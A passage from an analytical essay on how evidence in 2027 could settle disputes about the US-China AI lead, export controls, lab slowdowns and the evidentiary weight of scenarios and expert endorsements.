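Other disagreements should become easier to judge during 2027. If export controls can produce a lead of 12 months or more, Chinese models trained after the new limits of November 2026 should fall further behind on both public and private tests. Parrack's argument would gain support if a lab that had paused or slowed regained its position faster than its rivals advanced. If a Chinese lab held back a finished model for months, or the Chinese government let inspectors count its chips, that would be better evidence of China's intentions than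 any speech.

Scenarios can't settle these points, because their authors choose the facts in dispute. *AI 2027* shows how a theft could shrink a six-month lead to two months, and how pooled computing could make up for the loss, but not how likely either event is. Lifland's delay estimates are more precise, but they come from modelling a kind of automated research that nobody has fully observed.

Expert agreement on the size of the lead is also weaker evidence than the number of experts suggests, since most of them rely on the same few public indices. Many have something to gain, too. Anthropic would face less competition if the United States restricted Chinese developers, and Chinese officials want restrictions lifted. The American executives who endorsed a slowdown spoke against their commercial interest, which makes them more believable, but an endorsement without a number commits them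 to little. Anthropic's 14 days is a small commitment, but outside evaluators with access to the company's internal work can check it by seeing when the company starts using a new model for research.
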